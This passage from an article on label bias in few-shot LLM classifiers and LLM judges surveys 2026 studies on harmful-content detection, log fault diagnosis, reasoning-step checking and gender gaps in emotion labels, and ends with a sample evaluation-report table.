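| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 of 87 | 36 of 113 | 65.5% |
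| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 of 87 | 7 of 113 | 63.5% |

When three of the four labels were Yes, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than the humans' on one benchmark and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Its rate did not fall below the humans' on either benchmark when three of the four were No.

Overall agreement does not reveal the skew. The Yes-heavy prompt agreed with the humans about as often as the balanced ones, although it accepted 76% of wrong answers instead of 38% to 46%. A developer who switched to such a prompt between two versions of a video system could report a gain of nearly 30 points without improving any answers. It is easy to write a Yes-heavy prompt by mistake, because people tend to pick good answers as examples.

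An acceptance rate close to the humans' does not mean that the judge grades individual answers well. With the second balanced set, the judge's rate was within 1.5 points of the humans', but it graded 69 of the 200 answers wrongly.

There is fairly strong evidence that Yes labels inflate this judge's scores, but only weak evidence that No labels don't lower them. Each skewed mix has only one set of demonstrations. The Yes-heavy set also had two questions about timing and one about causes, while the other sets had one about timing and two about causes. The team argues that this difference is unlikely to explain a 30-point effect, because accuracy differs by only about nine points between question types. Recency could also contribute to the effect.

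With balanced demonstrations, the judge accepted between 2 points fewer and 2.5 points more answers than the humans did. This gives little support to the proposed explanation that the judge already leans toward Yes and that extra No labels first have to cancel that lean. The team did not record the probabilities that could confirm or rule out this explanation. GPT-3 followed the majority label in both directions on film reviews, so a No-heavy prompt may still skew some other judge.

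### Harmful content, fault diagnosis and error checking

Applied studies from 2026 report many large gaps between classes, but few vary the demonstrations in a way that would identify the cause.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four parts of a competition on harmful German posts. The system combined nine classifiers, but its macro-F1 still ranged from 89.6 on one part to 54.8 on another. The paper attributes the difficulty to harmful classes that are rare and share much of their language with harmless posts. A prompt free of label bias would face the same difficulty. Gnadt and colleagues, who worked on the defamation part, varied the label mix of their demonstrations. Their results are the clearest evidence in this area that demonstrations change how much harmful content a model detects.

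In the 2026 conference paper *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues tested three open models on ten datasets. One dataset contains 325 Bulgarian tweets about COVID-19, 97% of them harmless. On it, Llama 3.1 8B reached 37.2% accuracy without demonstrations and 30.2% with the study's two-shot prompts. At 30.2%, it must have misclassified at least 69% of the harmless tweets. Demonstrations can't have caused the skew, because it appears without them. Majority-label bias is also unlikely to explain the further drop, because the team balanced the classes in its demonstrations. One-shot prompts raised accuracy to 44.6%, so demonstrations had no consistent effect.

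The paper gives no class-level results for these prompts, and its conference checklist has "Not Applicable" for the question about the cost of misclassification. This is understandable, since Maggini and colleagues were comparing methods, not building a product, but a moderation team choosing a model from their tables would have to measure both kinds of error itself.

Fault diagnosis provides a case where demonstrations evidently did matter. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked models whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Each of their four datasets had 150 extracts, half of them faulty. Without demonstrations, Mistral-Small flagged 98.7% to 100% of the extracts in three datasets. Its accuracy was about 50%, but its F1 was 0.67, the score that any classifier gets on such data by flagging everything. (The paper gives a range of 0.67 to 0.72, but those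 accuracies rule out anything above 0.67.)

Adding two fixed examples shifted both models' predictions in the opposite direction on two datasets. In the most extreme case, a model flagged 1.6% of the extracts, so it found at most 3.2% of the faults. The examples were the only planned difference between the prompts, so they very probably caused the shift. But Patel and colleagues did not vary the examples' labels or order, so the cause could have been majority-label bias, recency bias or the examples' content.

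Predicted-class shares were again a poor guide to accuracy. The team calls a result degenerate if the model flags under 15% or over 85% of extracts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw three similar past incidents with each extract, it stayed within those limits on all four datasets. Its F1 scores and flag rates nevertheless imply that it found only 19 of 75 faults in one dataset and 17 of 75 in another. Pooling the datasets is even more misleading. Without examples, the same model flagged 51.8% of all extracts, which looks nearly perfect, but its rates on the individual datasets were 92%, 86%, 18% and 11%.

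*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested error checking by giving models 128 to 1,024 labelled reasoning steps and asking whether a new step was correct. Between 66% and 95% of the labelled steps were correct. On a task about tracking objects, Qwen3.5-27B judged 84.9% of 462 steps correctly, but it caught only 42 of the 104 wrong steps. Calling every step correct would have scored 77.5%. Llama 3.1 8B called every step correct on three of the five tasks, so it caught no errors on them.

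Mo and colleagues attribute this skew to majority-label bias. Most of their results fit that explanation, but one contradicts it. On word sorting, Qwen3.5-9B classified every step as wrong, although 82% of its labelled steps were correct. The researchers also never varied the label shares, so the cause remains unproven.

The alternative to few-shot prompting feeds the model's internal representation of each step to a separate predictor. With the same labelled steps, it caught 93 of the 104 wrong steps in the object task and accepted nearly as many correct ones as the few-shot prompt did, so it was clearly better there. The choice is less clear for arithmetic, where the few-shot prompt missed 41 of 88 wrong steps and rejected 64 of 363 correct ones, while the alternative missed 3 and rejected 155. The alternative has the higher balanced accuracy, but it is the better choice only if a missed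 error is worse than about 2.4 false alarms. That may be the case when checking an engineering calculation, but not in a tutoring program that would keep telling pupils their correct work was wrong.

### Bias toward a label and bias against a group

Label bias differs from bias against a social group, which means more errors, or more harmful ones, on texts by or about that group. A moderation prompt that wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts from every group may have a strong label bias, but it treats the groups alike. A prompt that flags 30% of harmless posts in one dialect and 5% of other harmless posts treats that dialect's users worse, although its overall class accuracies could look better. *SITO* found a difference of this kind between languages. Among harmless texts that closely resembled harmful ones, the service flagged 7 of 36 in Ukrainian and 3 of 111 in English.

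Demonstrations can connect the two biases if they push a label more strongly for one group than for another. Guo, Gao and colleagues, in *The Silent Amplifier*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, tested this with sentences that express anger, fear, joy or sadness and carry a male or female name or pronoun. These are results for sad sentences from OPT-6.7B, an older open model:

| Sad sentences about | Labelled sadness, no examples | Labelled sadness, with examples | Labelled fear, no examples | Labelled fear, with examples |
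|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 88% | 35% | 8% |
| Men | 68% | 42% | 21% | 54% |

If the groups of women and men are the same size, recall on sadness rose from 60% to 65% when the prompt included examples. The gap between women and men also grew from 16 points to 46 and changed direction. Someone who checked only per-class accuracy would have seen the small improvement and missed the change in the gap.

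This is an extreme case. Guo and colleagues picked OPT-6.7B because its gender gaps reached the highest values when examples were chosen at random. For each draw, they took the emotion with the largest gap in recall between women and men. That gap averaged 18 points and reached 47 in the worst draw. The percentages in the table are also consistent with groups of only about 24 sentences. However, the gap can be large even when accuracy is high. With a method that selects varied examples, the larger OPT-13B averaged 89% accuracy, but its worst draw had a gap of 38 points.

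The comparison shows that adding examples can change how a model treats the two groups, but not which feature of the examples is responsible. One possibility is that the examples accidentally pair a label with a gender. Eight demonstrations could consist of four fearful sentences about men and four sad sentences about women. The labels would be balanced, but the prompt would still associate men with fear. Balancing the examples by gender reduced the worst gap from 47 points to 33, but the average gap only from 18 to 17, so balancing gender alone doesn't solve the problem.

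A builder can guard against accidental pairings of group and label by counting labels within each group as well as across the whole prompt. If only names or pronouns reveal the group, the builder can measure the effect directly by swapping them in the test texts and counting how many predictions change. Otherwise, the test set needs enough texts from each group in each class, which multiplies the labelling work.

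### What an evaluation report should state

A report on a few-shot classifier has to describe the prompts as well as the errors, because another draw of examples may give different results. For moderation prompt A, it could include these invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and method | Exact model version, template, scoring rule and any calibration |
| Label counts | Eight demonstrations: four abusive, four harmless |
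| Example draws | Five sets; recall on abuse from 83% to 92% |
| Orders tried | Four per set, two ending in each label; recall varied by up to 6 points within a set |
| Test texts | 400 abusive and 1,000 harmless posts, none used to choose the prompt |
| Accuracy on abusive posts | 90% (95% interval 87% to 93%) |
| Accuracy on harmless posts | 90% (95% interval 88% to 92%) |
| Same prompt without demonstrations | 78% of abusive and 94% of harmless posts right |
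| Errors per 10,000 posts at 2% abuse | 15 to 27 missed, about 810 to 1,180 wrongly flagged |

The intervals apply to one fixed prompt, so results across different draws and orders of demonstrations need to be reported separately. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, adding one draw of a single demonstration to a prompt that had none raised the judge's acceptance rate by 16.1 points. The average increase over five draws was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. The paper recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four draws, the result for the same setup without demonstrations, and a check against human labels on each kind of data.

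For a hosted model, the table also needs a line showing how much the results change between identical runs. In the *SITO* audit, recall on a category of English texts moved by up to 3.4 points between two runs, so a difference of that size between two prompts would be little evidence that either is better. A report should also include the full confusion matrix as counts, separately for each dataset and group, so that readers who weigh errors differently or have a different class mix can redo the calculation.
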